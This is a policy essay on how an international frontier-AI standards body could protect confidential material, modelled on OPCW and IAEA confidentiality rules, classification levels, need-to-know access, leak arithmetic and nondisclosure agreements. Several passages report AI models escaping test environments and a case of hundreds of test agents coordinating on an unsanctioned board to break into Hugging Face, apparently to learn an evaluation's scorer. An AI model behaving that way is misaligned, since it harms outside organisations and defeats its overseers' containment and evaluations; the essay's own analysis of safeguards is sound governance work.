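# Protecting Sensitive Frontier AI Information Held by an International Standards Body

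## What the body would hold, and who would want it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of developers, mostly private companies, build them. Researchers and officials have proposed an international standards body that would set safety standards for these systems, check whether developers meet them, or both. The body would need technical material that developers and governments keep secret, such as evidence of how a model could be misused or details of how its developer protects it. A leak of this material could make the world less safe than it would be without the body. The body could also lose its sources, because a developer that has seen a competitor's files leak will share as little as the law allows.

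The first safeguard open to such a body is to collect less. The others are limits on who sees the material, nondisclosure agreements, punishment for leaks, cyber and physical security, restrictions on what member governments receive, and arrangements for examining material without moving it from where it is held. No international body appears to hold frontier AI secrets today, so there is no record of how well these measures would protect them. The nearest evidence is by analogy, from the inspectorates for chemical weapons and nuclear material and from the outside evaluators who now examine AI companies' models.

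### Why ordinary standards bodies need few secrets

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to the management of AI. Their committees work by consensus. National standards organisations send experts, many of whom work for the firms that will use the standard. The experts debate drafts, the members vote, and anyone may buy the published standard. A firm that shared its secrets with such a committee would be showing them to its competitors, so firms share only what they are willing to reveal. ISO does not check whether companies comply with its standards. Separate certification firms do that under their own contracts and keep their clients' files. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, found that ISO and IEC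 had begun setting standards for AI, but that there was little international work on implementation, oversight or certification.

Other tasks require secret information. A capability threshold is the point beyond which a model requires stronger protection, such as when it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. To set one, the body's experts have to know what current models do with their safeguards switched off, and which tests separate real help from textbook knowledge. Checking compliance requires different information. A rule that developers must protect their models against a well-funded intelligence service means little unless someone inspects the protection, and whoever inspects it learns where it is weak. A registry of incidents would collect accounts of how systems failed, sometimes before anyone has fixed the flaw.

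The body often cannot collect safety evidence without also collecting trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and their evaluators said that what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, leading to arguments and redactions.

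### The proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulators, rather than companies. States could then refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The proposal is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to oversee the airlines. This approach helps protect confidentiality because developers' secrets can stay with the national regulator while the international auditors read laws, procedures and inspection records. But to check that a regulator enforces its rules, auditors have to open some case files, which contain what the developers told the regulator.

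Ho and colleagues sort the possible functions into four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, and could presumably work mostly from published research. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance through audits, certificates or licences. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or distribute advanced systems for societies that lack them, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. An institution needs more secret information the more closely it works with the models, and Ho and colleagues list model access among the chief difficulties of the Safety Project. They also note that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable rules, partly for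 fear that someone there will steal proprietary information. Developers would have the same fear about a standards body that recruits staff from those countries.

The most detailed list of security measures was written for a body that would do far more than set standards. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single institution with a monopoly on building advanced AI, backed by a worldwide ban on other training runs above a set amount of computing power. They want it to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its sensitive systems would run on specialised encrypted hardware with no connection to outside networks. The site would be physically isolated in a neutral location, with biometric access controls, video surveillance and patrols. Scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and they would undergo strict background checks and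 monitoring of their private lives. They would also sign nondisclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and non-compete clauses to keep them out of similar AI projects after they leave.

Much of this list would apply to a standards body, but it describes a laboratory guarding its own work. A standards body would guard work that belongs to the originators (the developers or states that supplied it), who would go on using it. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its nature secret from the public from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This precedent is weaker than it seems, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and a frontier AI body has more to fear from states that spy on it than from the public. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusive membership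 may trade off directly against security. Their remedy is to let many states join the ban while few take part in the most advanced research. A standards body could copy that arrangement, but the states left out of the research would then have to accept standards based on evidence they could not see.

In October 2026 several hundred scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal in an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The letter followed incidents in which such models got out of badly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, which counts 463 signatories, the letter recommends that developers at first keep these models off outside networks altogether. It also recommends that an international body standardise safer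 ways of giving them access and record containment failures, which "must be reported to the body and eventually made public". Most of the confidentiality problem comes from the delay between report and publication, when the body would hold a file of methods by which AI systems have escaped, some of which might still work.

Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter has no legal force and does not establish an institution. The article also mentions a technology stability council that would assess models, a separate idea that Canada's AI minister discussed with his G7 counterparts in September. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in a July essay that a standards body develop benchmarks of AI risk, with the US government helping to launch it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic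 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies intend to set up an authority modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

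How many secrets an international body would hold depends on which of these designs governments choose. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a layered arrangement is taking shape in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce them and independent evaluators verify compliance. Governments and evaluators would then hold most of the sensitive material, and the international layer could stay nearly as open as ISO. But a state that doubts another state's evaluators would have only their word to go on.

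### The kinds of material

The table below lists eight kinds of material that the body could access under at least one of these designs. The entries are judgements based on the nature of the material, and there is no history of leaks from such a body to check them against.

| Material | Harm from disclosure | How long it stays sensitive | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief can run the model without its safeguards | Until freely available models match it | No |
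| Training methods | Rivals save months of work and expense | Until others discover or publish them | No |
| Security architecture | Attackers learn where to aim | Until the developer rebuilds its defences | Mostly, at a cost |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers gain a ready way in | Until users install the repair | For the future, yes; for break-ins already made, no |
| Hazardous test transcripts | Readers get practical help towards a weapon | Possibly decades | No |
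| Incident reports | Imitation, liability and embarrassment | Weeks or months for the technical detail | In part |
| Secret test questions | Developers can train on them, and scores lose their meaning | As long as the test is in use | Yes, by writing new questions |
| Summary results | Usually slight; can point to a weak model or move a share price | Until publication | Seldom necessary |

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. With some further training, a thief can usually also remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. As Biometric Update notes, nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control. The developer also cannot change or disable the stolen copy. The harm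 does shrink over time, as openly released models improve and the stolen model loses its advantage over them.

Training methods cover the model's architecture, the choice of data and the many small decisions that make a large training run succeed. The damage from losing them is mainly commercial, although a state trying to catch up would also value them. Developers guard this material even from outsiders to whom they give broad access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, model architecture stayed off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. An international body should expect no better terms without a treaty or a law behind it.

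Hazardous test transcripts are easy to overlook. Evaluators test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent or a pathogen by asking it to, and if it succeeds, the transcript contains that help. A good answer stays dangerous long after the model is obsolete, because the underlying chemistry and biology don't change. Data on dangerous viruses poses a similar problem for biologists. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should have such data, but that it should not be posted where downloads can't be tracked. She adds that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, and a standards body sorting its transcripts would presumably face the same uncertainty. The article also notes that even if a developer leaves hazardous data out of a model's training, third parties can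 later train the model on whatever remains online. A leaked transcript could therefore be misused both by people who read it and as training data.

A leak of security architecture, vulnerabilities or test questions is harmful, but the owner can respond if it discovers the leak. The developer can move its keys and rebuild its defences, the software maker can issue a patch, and the examiners can write a new test. A spy who copies a network plan undetected can use it for as long as the plan stays accurate. Keeping test questions secret also creates a problem for any standard that relies on them, because outsiders cannot check what the questions measure.

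Incident reports mix material of very different sensitivity. The signatories of the October letter want publication so that others can learn from failures, and one of them, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, compared the idea to the study of air accidents, according to Arab 48. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The aviation comparison is imperfect, because a crash report rarely helps anyone bring down another aircraft, while an account of how a model got out of its test environment may help someone repeat the escape. But many of these failures may have been ordinary. The letter calls some of them "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight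 Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, also sees mainly engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If they are right, the failures can be fixed quickly, and the technical case for secrecy soon lapses. A developer might still want a long delay to avoid embarrassment, but that gives the body little reason to grant one.

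Summary results, such as whether a model passed, are the natural thing to publish, but even they can be sensitive. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed a common text on AI security. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results of evaluations would go into a public directory. Somebody will have to decide which results are non-sensitive. From a bare statement that a model's safeguards against weapons questions failed, a malicious user could learn which model to try.

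### Who would want it

Developers already hold most of these secrets on their own premises, where thieves can try to steal them. A standards body would add a second place to steal them from. If it collected information widely, it would also hold the secrets of rival companies and rival states together, which no single developer's network does.

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable adversaries. They have money and patience, they can recruit staff or break into networks, and they have already targeted the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Weights and training methods would interest them most if their country lagged behind in AI. The developer's security architecture would interest them in any case, because it would help them plan a later attack on the developer.

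Member governments are harder to classify, because they own the body. They sit on its governing council, pay for it and nominate some of its staff, so a government that wants a competitor's secrets may not need to break in when it can ask for a briefing. Governments also originate secrets of their own, and may keep material from the body altogether. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Until October the United States also blocked its developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, according to CNA. Almost everyone in the secretariat, the body's permanent staff, would be a foreign national to any one developer's government, and a government that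 is reluctant to share models with a close ally's institute will be more reluctant to share sensitive material with the secretariat.

Rival developers are less inclined to break in and have a simpler way to get the information, which is to hire people who know it. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worry evaluators working inside one company could take proprietary information to another. Few people have the skills to judge a frontier model, and developers are the obvious next employers for anyone who leaves a standards body.

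An insider is anyone with authorised access who leaks, steals or mishandles information. Some insiders act for money or for a foreign intelligence service, and others send a file to the wrong address by mistake. An official may also leak a confidential finding that a model is dangerous because they believe the public should know. Strict secrecy makes this last kind of leak more likely, at least where it covers evidence of risk to the public.

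Criminals would care most about vulnerabilities, which they can use or sell, and about anything a developer would pay to keep secret. Better AI tools make this group larger. In an open letter quoted by DW, technology companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are the newest entry on the list. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Hugging Face recovered traces of some 17,600 actions over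 about five days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) judged that the attack seemed aimed primarily at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. A standards body would keep scoring rules and secret questions for such systems, and an agent under test may go looking for them without any human telling it to.

### The chemical and nuclear inspectorates

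The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now binds nearly every state. Member states declare their past weapons programmes and the industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. The inspectors oversaw the destruction of the declared stockpiles until it was completed in 2023. At the plants, most of which are civilian, they may see production processes, quantities and layouts that the owner's competitors would want to know.

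One task of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States report how much material they have and submit the designs of their facilities. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency therefore has information on where the material is, how facilities work inside and, in some cases, commercially valuable details of how a plant enriches uranium. Ho and colleagues name the IAEA as one of the models for their proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization.

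Both inspectorates handle others' secrets with staff from countries that distrust one another, as a frontier AI body would have to. The OPCW is the closer match in one respect, because many of the sites it visits belong to private firms with competitors.

The comparison is weaker for theft. Someone who steals uranium has to move a heavy, radioactive substance, and the theft leaves a gap in the accounts that an inspector can find. A thief can copy a model's weights in full and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Stolen nuclear knowledge has also done great damage. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked, to Pakistan. But Pakistan then needed years, a large plant and many imported parts before it could enrich uranium for a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs computers to run it, but can rent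 or buy them.

Much of the know-how is also small enough to remember. An AI researcher who has learned why one training run succeeded and another failed can use that knowledge at the next employer with enough chips. Searching staff as they leave would not detect it, and a court would struggle to separate it from ordinary professional skill. A chemist may also memorize a process, but she still has to obtain the precursors and build the plant, and the convention's controls apply to both.

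Finally, an IAEA inspector can often use a scale and a detector to establish what matters, how much material there is and how enriched it is, without learning how to build a weapon from it. Frontier AI has no such instrument yet. Judging a model's risk tends to expose the examiner to the details the developer most wants to protect, so the experience of the two inspectorates is a better guide to handling reports, plans and test results than to holding weights or training methods. The body may protect weights and training methods best by never taking them in, because their disclosure can't be remedied.

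## Collecting less and restricting who sees it

A standards body that refuses to accept model weights and training methods must still protect much other sensitive material. The OPCW has handled comparable material for decades. Its basic rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention and so binds every member state. The *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) expands this short annex into detailed procedures. The secretariat requests only the information it needs, classifies it, stores it securely, and gives access only to people whose work requires it.

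### Asking for less

Under the annex, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work in good time, and it must specify as precisely as possible what a state has to show it. Inspectors who find anything unrelated to chemical weapons may not write it down. If their equipment records it anyway, they must return the record to the inspected state or destroy it under the state's supervision, and they may not share it even within the team.

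The OPCW policy treats dust, filters and clothing as possible carriers of information, because a laboratory could analyse the residue to learn about a process. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, leave personal articles outside an area, or leave equipment behind at the plant. An AI evaluator also carries away information in notes, screenshots and a laptop's command history.

The inspected state has an obvious interest in defining what is relevant narrowly. It may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. But if the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that a fact bears on compliance, the state can't keep it out of their preliminary findings. Without a similar rule, a standards body would in effect let developers choose its questions.

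The European Union's AI Act already applies the principle. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary to assess an AI system's risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it.

Even a body that collects only what it needs may need a great deal. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists what an independent verifier may need from a developer: technical documentation, training data and design methods, testing protocols, configuration records, pre-release performance and error data, and access to intermediate states of the system. The list covers most of what a developer would want to keep to itself. It is meant for verifiers who examine a system's effects on society as well as its capabilities, so a body with a narrower task could manage with less. Developers have withheld such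 information from outsiders before, and one with something to hide could cite minimisation as a respectable reason to do so again.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares the risk of giving internal auditors access to information with the assurance lost by refusing it. It divides the information into four categories: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, and auditors cannot plan properly without it. Technical information carries the highest risk, but auditors who see none of it cannot give any assurance about the model itself. For the two categories in between, restricted access can leave auditors knowing what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

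The risks would be greater for an international body because its staff are outsiders. It could ask freely for governance documents, but request technical material only when it can name a specific question that nothing else would answer. For instance, to check that a model's safeguards work, it might ask how many of 500 hazardous requests the model answered, without collecting the answers themselves.

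### Classifying what arrives

The secretariat checks every document it obtains for confidential information. Staff consider how much damage disclosure could do and how much it could benefit a particular person, firm or state. They then assign anything confidential to one of three classification levels.

| Level | Damage test | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Disclosure would be prejudicial to the effectiveness or credibility of the Convention, or to the interests of a state, a firm, a government body or an individual | General reports on verification; routine confidential correspondence |
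| Protected | Disclosure may cause substantial damage to any of these | Inspection reports and plans; unpublished information about production processes |
| Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause serious damage to the Convention or its aims, or, through national security or commercial secrecy, to a state, firm, government body or individual | Samples and their analysis; process diagrams; site plans; detailed customer lists |

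A state's annual declaration can fall under any of the three, depending on how sensitive the state considers it.

"Substantial" and "serious" are hard to tell apart, and the tests don't quantify either. The top level also covers only disclosures that would do damage, while the middle level covers those that may. Someone applying the tests literally could therefore assign only the middle level to a transcript with a slim chance of helping a reader kill thousands of people. A frontier AI body would do better to set levels by the worst harm that could plausibly follow from disclosure.

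A document's classification level determines how staff handle it, such as where they lock it up and how they may copy it, but who may read it depends on need-to-know. When staff draw on classified sources, they give the new document at least the level of the most sensitive source, and a higher level if the combination reveals more than the sources did separately. To make the less sensitive parts easier to share, they can mark each paragraph with its own level or put the sensitive parts in an annex.

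A state has the authority to set the classification level of the information it supplies. If it sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, assigns a provisional level and promptly consults the state. Unmarked sensitive information that inspectors see on site counts as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise. When the secretariat writes a document, the author proposes a level and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision.

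The same authorities reclassify and declassify. The secretariat changes an item's classification level if the state that supplied it asks, though the Director-General may first discuss the consequences with that state. Other states that have received the item, and secretariat officials from branch head upwards who use it, may also request a change if they show a clear operational need. The secretariat cannot lower or remove the classification of anything a state supplied without that state's written consent, even when the material appears in one of the secretariat's own reports. Declassified information still needs separate approval before public release.

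A frontier AI body would have to decide who takes the state's role in these rules. The OPCW deals with governments even when the secrets belong to a chemical company. If developers sent files to the body directly, they would presumably also set the classification levels. The rules would then have to cover a developer going bankrupt, because otherwise nobody could consent to changing a file's level and the file would stay secret indefinitely.

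### Storage and need-to-know

OPCW (2008), in a supplement to its handbook on declarations, asked states not to send confidential documents by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. Instead, a state's representative made an appointment and handed the document over in front of two staff members, who checked the representative's identity card. The state received a signed receipt. When the OPCW provided confidential papers for meetings of the member states, each state could collect one copy. The OPCW kept even unclassified material from states under strict control.

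Inside the secretariat, the rules require a record of who has had access to each confidential item and when. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires a senior colleague's recorded consent, and every copy is numbered. Where the work allows, files about a particular plant use a code to conceal its identity, so a stray page is less useful to whoever finds it. Inspectors can also leave documents locked up at the plant if they need them only during a visit.

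Need-to-know is the rule that a person sees confidential information only if a defined task requires it. At the OPCW, rank alone does not entitle anyone to see such information. Each post in the secretariat has a formal description that specifies what confidential information, if any, its holder needs. A senior official who grants access to Protected or Highly Protected material must cite the specific duty that requires it. For Highly Protected material, the official must also set out the scope of access in writing, case by case. The Director-General has the final say.

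Access is easier to withdraw when it is tied to an official's post. If an official moves from inspecting plants to organising workshops, the new post does not include access to the plant files, and anyone who compares the access list with the staff list can see that the permission should have ended.

The secretariat also has to notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. This gives the state time to object, for example because the employee used to work for a competitor. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed designation serves the same purpose.

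The same month could be too long for AI, because a new vulnerability, or a new account of how a model got out of its test environment, may need expert attention within days. A standards body could deal with this by telling governments and developers in advance about a small standing group that is allowed to read urgent reports from any of them.

While states were still negotiating the convention, a paper published by IAI, an Italian research institute, warned that need-to-know was likely to prove ineffective without procedures to support it. Access records, post descriptions and numbered copies are such procedures, but they can fail if nobody controls computer administrators, who can often open files their work doesn't require. In 2024 the secretariat introduced a tool to manage and monitor privileged accounts, which have this kind of access, according to the need-to-know principle (OPCW,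 2025).

### Why the number of readers matters

Suppose that each reader of a file has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, and that readers leak independently of one another. The chance that one reader keeps the secret for the year is 1 − p, and the chance that all n readers keep it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5 per cent, this comes to about 9.5 per cent for 20 readers and 63 per cent for 200. The 0.5 per cent is illustrative and isn't based on a measured leak rate. The OPCW reports that cases of member states mishandling confidential information fell from 25 to 10 in 2024, after training, but mishandling doesn't necessarily cause a leak.

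Extra years have the same effect as extra readers. Twenty people who can read a file for ten years also produce a 63 per cent chance of a leak, if the yearly rate stays the same. At this rate, a body that wanted to keep the yearly risk below 1 per cent could admit only two readers. Making each reader more reliable, through careful vetting and secrecy agreements, helps as much as having fewer of them. If p falls to a tenth of its value, 200 readers carry the same 9.5 per cent risk as 20 did before.

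*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a fuller model and found that conspiracies with 1,000 or more participants quickly become untenable. According to the University of Oxford, the equation accounts for the number of conspirators, the passage of time and the conspirators' deaths. Grimes estimated the leak rate from three real cases, including Prism, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. He deliberately overestimated how many people knew and how long they kept quiet, which makes the estimated rate too low if anything. But all three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept pushes the estimate up. Participants in wrongdoing also have a motive to talk that a standards body's staff would seldom have about a developer's network plan.

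Independence is the weakest assumption in the formula. An intruder who breaks into the storage system gets the file no matter how few people are allowed to read it. If the chance of such a break-in is 5 per cent a year, the total risk with 20 readers is about 14 per cent, and reducing the number of readers cannot bring it below 5 per cent. Leaks by staff can also cluster, since a scandal inside the body might push several people towards disclosure in the same month. For a given average rate, clustering makes both a year with no leaks and a year with several leaks more likely than the formula implies.

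The probability p may rise with the number of readers. A foreign intelligence service that can recruit from 200 people is more likely to find someone in debt, and each of the 200 knows that investigators would struggle to trace a leak. The formula is therefore better for comparing two access lists than for predicting how often files will leak.

### A worked file

Suppose a developer sends a standards body a file to show that its new model meets rules on dangerous capabilities and security. The file contains summary scores, hazardous test transcripts, descriptions of the developer's security architecture and of an unrepaired vulnerability, and the model's weights, which didn't need to be included. The table below uses the OPCW's three classification levels. No existing body has classified such a file, so the entries are judgements, and the numbers of readers are illustrative.

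| Item | Level | Place of storage | Readers | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Restricted | The body's ordinary secure file system | About 20: the assessment team and the staff who draft the standard | On publication, or after six months |
| Hazardous test transcripts | Highly Protected | A few disputed samples on a computer with no network connection; the rest stay with the developer | 3: two specialists in the hazard and a reviewer | The body destroys its copies within 90 days; the contents stay secret |
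| Security architecture | Highly Protected | Full plans stay with the developer; the body stores only its findings | 4: the security assessors | When the developer has rebuilt its defences, with a review every year |
| Unpatched vulnerability | Highly Protected | A separate encrypted store | 2: duty officers from the standing group | Falls to Restricted once users have installed the repair, with a review after 90 days at the latest |
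| Model weights | None, because the body refuses them | Nowhere | None | Staff destroy any copy that arrives and confirm this in writing |

The body has to split the file as soon as it arrives. A document takes the level of its most sensitive part, so the whole file would be Highly Protected if it weren't split. The 20 people who need the scores would either go without them or get access to the transcripts as well.

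For most purposes the body needs only the number of hazardous answers and the scores that graders gave them. It needs the transcripts themselves when the developer and the graders disagree about whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon. Under the earlier assumptions, the risk of a leak is about 0.4 per cent if three people can read the transcripts for 90 days, compared with 9.5 per cent if 20 people can read them for a year. The transcripts need a destruction date but no declassification date, because their contents stay dangerous.

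A one-line finding that a security control failed its test is as sensitive as the full security architecture plans. The body could keep that finding at the top level until the developer has fixed the control, then move it to a lower level.

The body has a better reason to hold details of the vulnerability. Other developers may run the same software, and the body could not warn them if it knew only that a flaw existed. But each detailed warning shows the flaw to more people, so where possible the body should send out a repair or a temporary workaround without explaining how to exploit the flaw. The body can do without the weights, because it can learn most of what it needs by testing the model where it already runs.

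### Too much secrecy, for too long

An originator loses little by choosing too high a level but may suffer for choosing one that is too low, so levels tend to drift upwards. In one extreme case, the protected information is a country's name. A member that the OPCW calls only "a State Party" finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2008, according to the OPCW report for that year. In its report on 2024, issued in November 2025, the OPCW still withholds the name because the state asked the secretariat to regard it as highly protected, but it names the other seven states that declared chemical weapons. South Korea is not among the seven, and Forman and Kelle (2022) openly count it as a possessor state. The secrecy probably does little harm in this case, but staff who guard an open secret at the highest level have less reason to take the label seriously elsewhere.

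Under the OPCW policy, a state may not use classification to conceal a violation of the convention. This rule is hard to enforce through the classification system because the Director-General needs the state's written consent to lower a level. A frontier AI body could require the originator to state what harm disclosing each item would cause, and let an independent reviewer lower the level if the explanation is weak. Some developers would then send less information. The body could reassure them by letting the reviewer change only how staff handle the item, not whether the public may see it.

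Secrecy also lasts too long. The annex calls for criteria on how long confidentiality is justified, but under the policy a classification has no end date unless the state sets one. The Director-General may periodically ask states to declassify old records, but they can decline. As the archive grows, more people have read parts of it, because new staff replace those who leave and former staff remember what they saw.

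For most AI material, a classification should lapse on a set date unless the originator renews it and gives a reason. Hazardous transcripts are the exception, because their classification could lapse when nobody is paying attention. The body should destroy them instead, but it may then lack evidence if a developer disputes a finding a year later. One solution is for the body to keep a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short string computed from the text that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered it. The developer would have to keep the original and produce it in a dispute, and the body would check that its hash matched.

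### Errors that colleagues never see

Narrow access also keeps out people who could catch mistakes. For example, a grader with no training in chemistry might give full marks to a model's instructions for making a nerve agent. A chemist would see that the third step cannot work, but if no chemist is on the access list, the body will report that the model is more dangerous than it is. It would be worse if the grader overlooked a working method because it was badly written, and the body understated the danger.

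Suppose each qualified reader has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a given error. The chance that at least one reader spots it is then 66 per cent with three readers, 97 per cent with ten and 99.9 per cent with twenty. With p still at 0.5 per cent, the yearly risk of a leak is 1.5 per cent with three readers, 4.9 per cent with ten and 9.5 per cent with twenty. Going from three readers to ten therefore raises the chance of catching the error by about 31 percentage points and the leak risk by about three, but going from ten to twenty adds less than three points to the chance of catching it and nearly five to the leak risk.

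These figures are also illustrative, and they overstate the benefit of large groups, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. A body that can admit only three readers should therefore choose people with different expertise. For summary scores, having ten or twenty readers is easily worth the risk. For transcripts, even a small extra chance of a leak may be too much, but colleagues without access can still check the sampling, the statistics and the marking rules.

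Strict need-to-know rules also prevent assessors from comparing files. An assessor who sees only one developer's file cannot notice that a rival has the same flaw, or that two assessment teams have given different marks to nearly identical answers. Someone has to compare the files to find such problems, and that person would know more about the weaknesses of the leading developers than almost anyone who works for them. The body would need to vet that person more thoroughly than the rest of its staff.

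## Nondisclosure agreements and staff vetting

Access rules determine who may read a file, but not what the reader does with the information afterwards. A standards body would also depend on promises, usually in the form of nondisclosure agreements, and on hiring people who are likely to keep them. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which someone who receives confidential information agrees not to pass it on or use it for anything but the agreed purpose.

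### What an agreement contains

A nondisclosure agreement first defines the information it covers. Lawyers normally exclude anything the recipient already knew, finds in public sources or works out independently. The last exclusion would matter to a standards body if, for example, one developer reported a flaw in confidence and the body's own assessors later found the same flaw in a competitor's model. Without the exclusion, the body might be unable to tell the competitor about the flaw.

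Permitted uses are harder to settle. A developer may readily let the body use its files to check compliance. But the body also wants to write better standards, and a standard that draws on one developer's best safeguard reveals something about that safeguard to every other developer. The agreement should specify whether the body may use what it learns in a general form, and who decides when the form is general enough.

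The agreement also sets how long the duty of confidentiality lasts and what the recipient must return or destroy at the end, which must include notes and backup copies as well as the original files. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses such terms for outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. One option it describes is to have a third party hold the evaluators' notes in escrow.

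The most common exception in nondisclosure agreements is for disclosure that a court or law requires. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's forensic report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators notify the developer of any such demand, where the law permits, and ask the court to keep the material confidential. An international body would be better protected from these demands than a private evaluator if its founding treaty put its archives beyond the reach of national courts, as such treaties usually do.

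The usual remedies for breach of a nondisclosure agreement are a court order to stop the disclosure and compensation for the loss. The order is of little use once a file has spread, and no employee could pay for the loss of a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The employer might not pay either. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation is not liable when members of its secretariat breach confidentiality.

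A standards body would need an agreement with each developer on how it will treat the developer's information, and an agreement with each employee to follow the body's rules. It is better for employees to sign only with the body. A developer might prefer that they sign with it directly so that it could sue them, but then a company under review could threaten legal action against the people judging it. OPCW staff sign with the secretariat, and not with the states or firms they inspect.

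### Contracts and statutory duties

The OPCW requires every staff member, including consultants and other contracted personnel, to sign an individual secrecy agreement. Where necessary, it also makes secrecy agreements with authorised outside bodies. A frontier AI standards body would need such agreements with any laboratory or computing firm that handled its files.

The individual agreement lasts through employment and for five years afterwards. The convention also imposes a duty of silence with no end date. The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* extend this duty beyond classified material to any unpublished information that staff know through their position. Staff may never use this information for private advantage, and they need the Director-General's written approval to publish anything based on it.

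The five-year limit matters more because staff turn over quickly. Professional staff may serve for no more than seven years in total, according to a vacancy notice for the OPCW's *Head Confidentiality and Information Security*. If a body had 100 such posts and everyone served the full seven years, about 14 people would leave each year. After 20 years there would be about 286 former staff, of whom about 71 would still be within the five years and about 215 would be bound only by the general duty. The general duty may be enough to protect an old security plan, but a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen would still be dangerous. A standards body could base the length of the agreement on the material it covers, with no end date for the most hazardous kinds.

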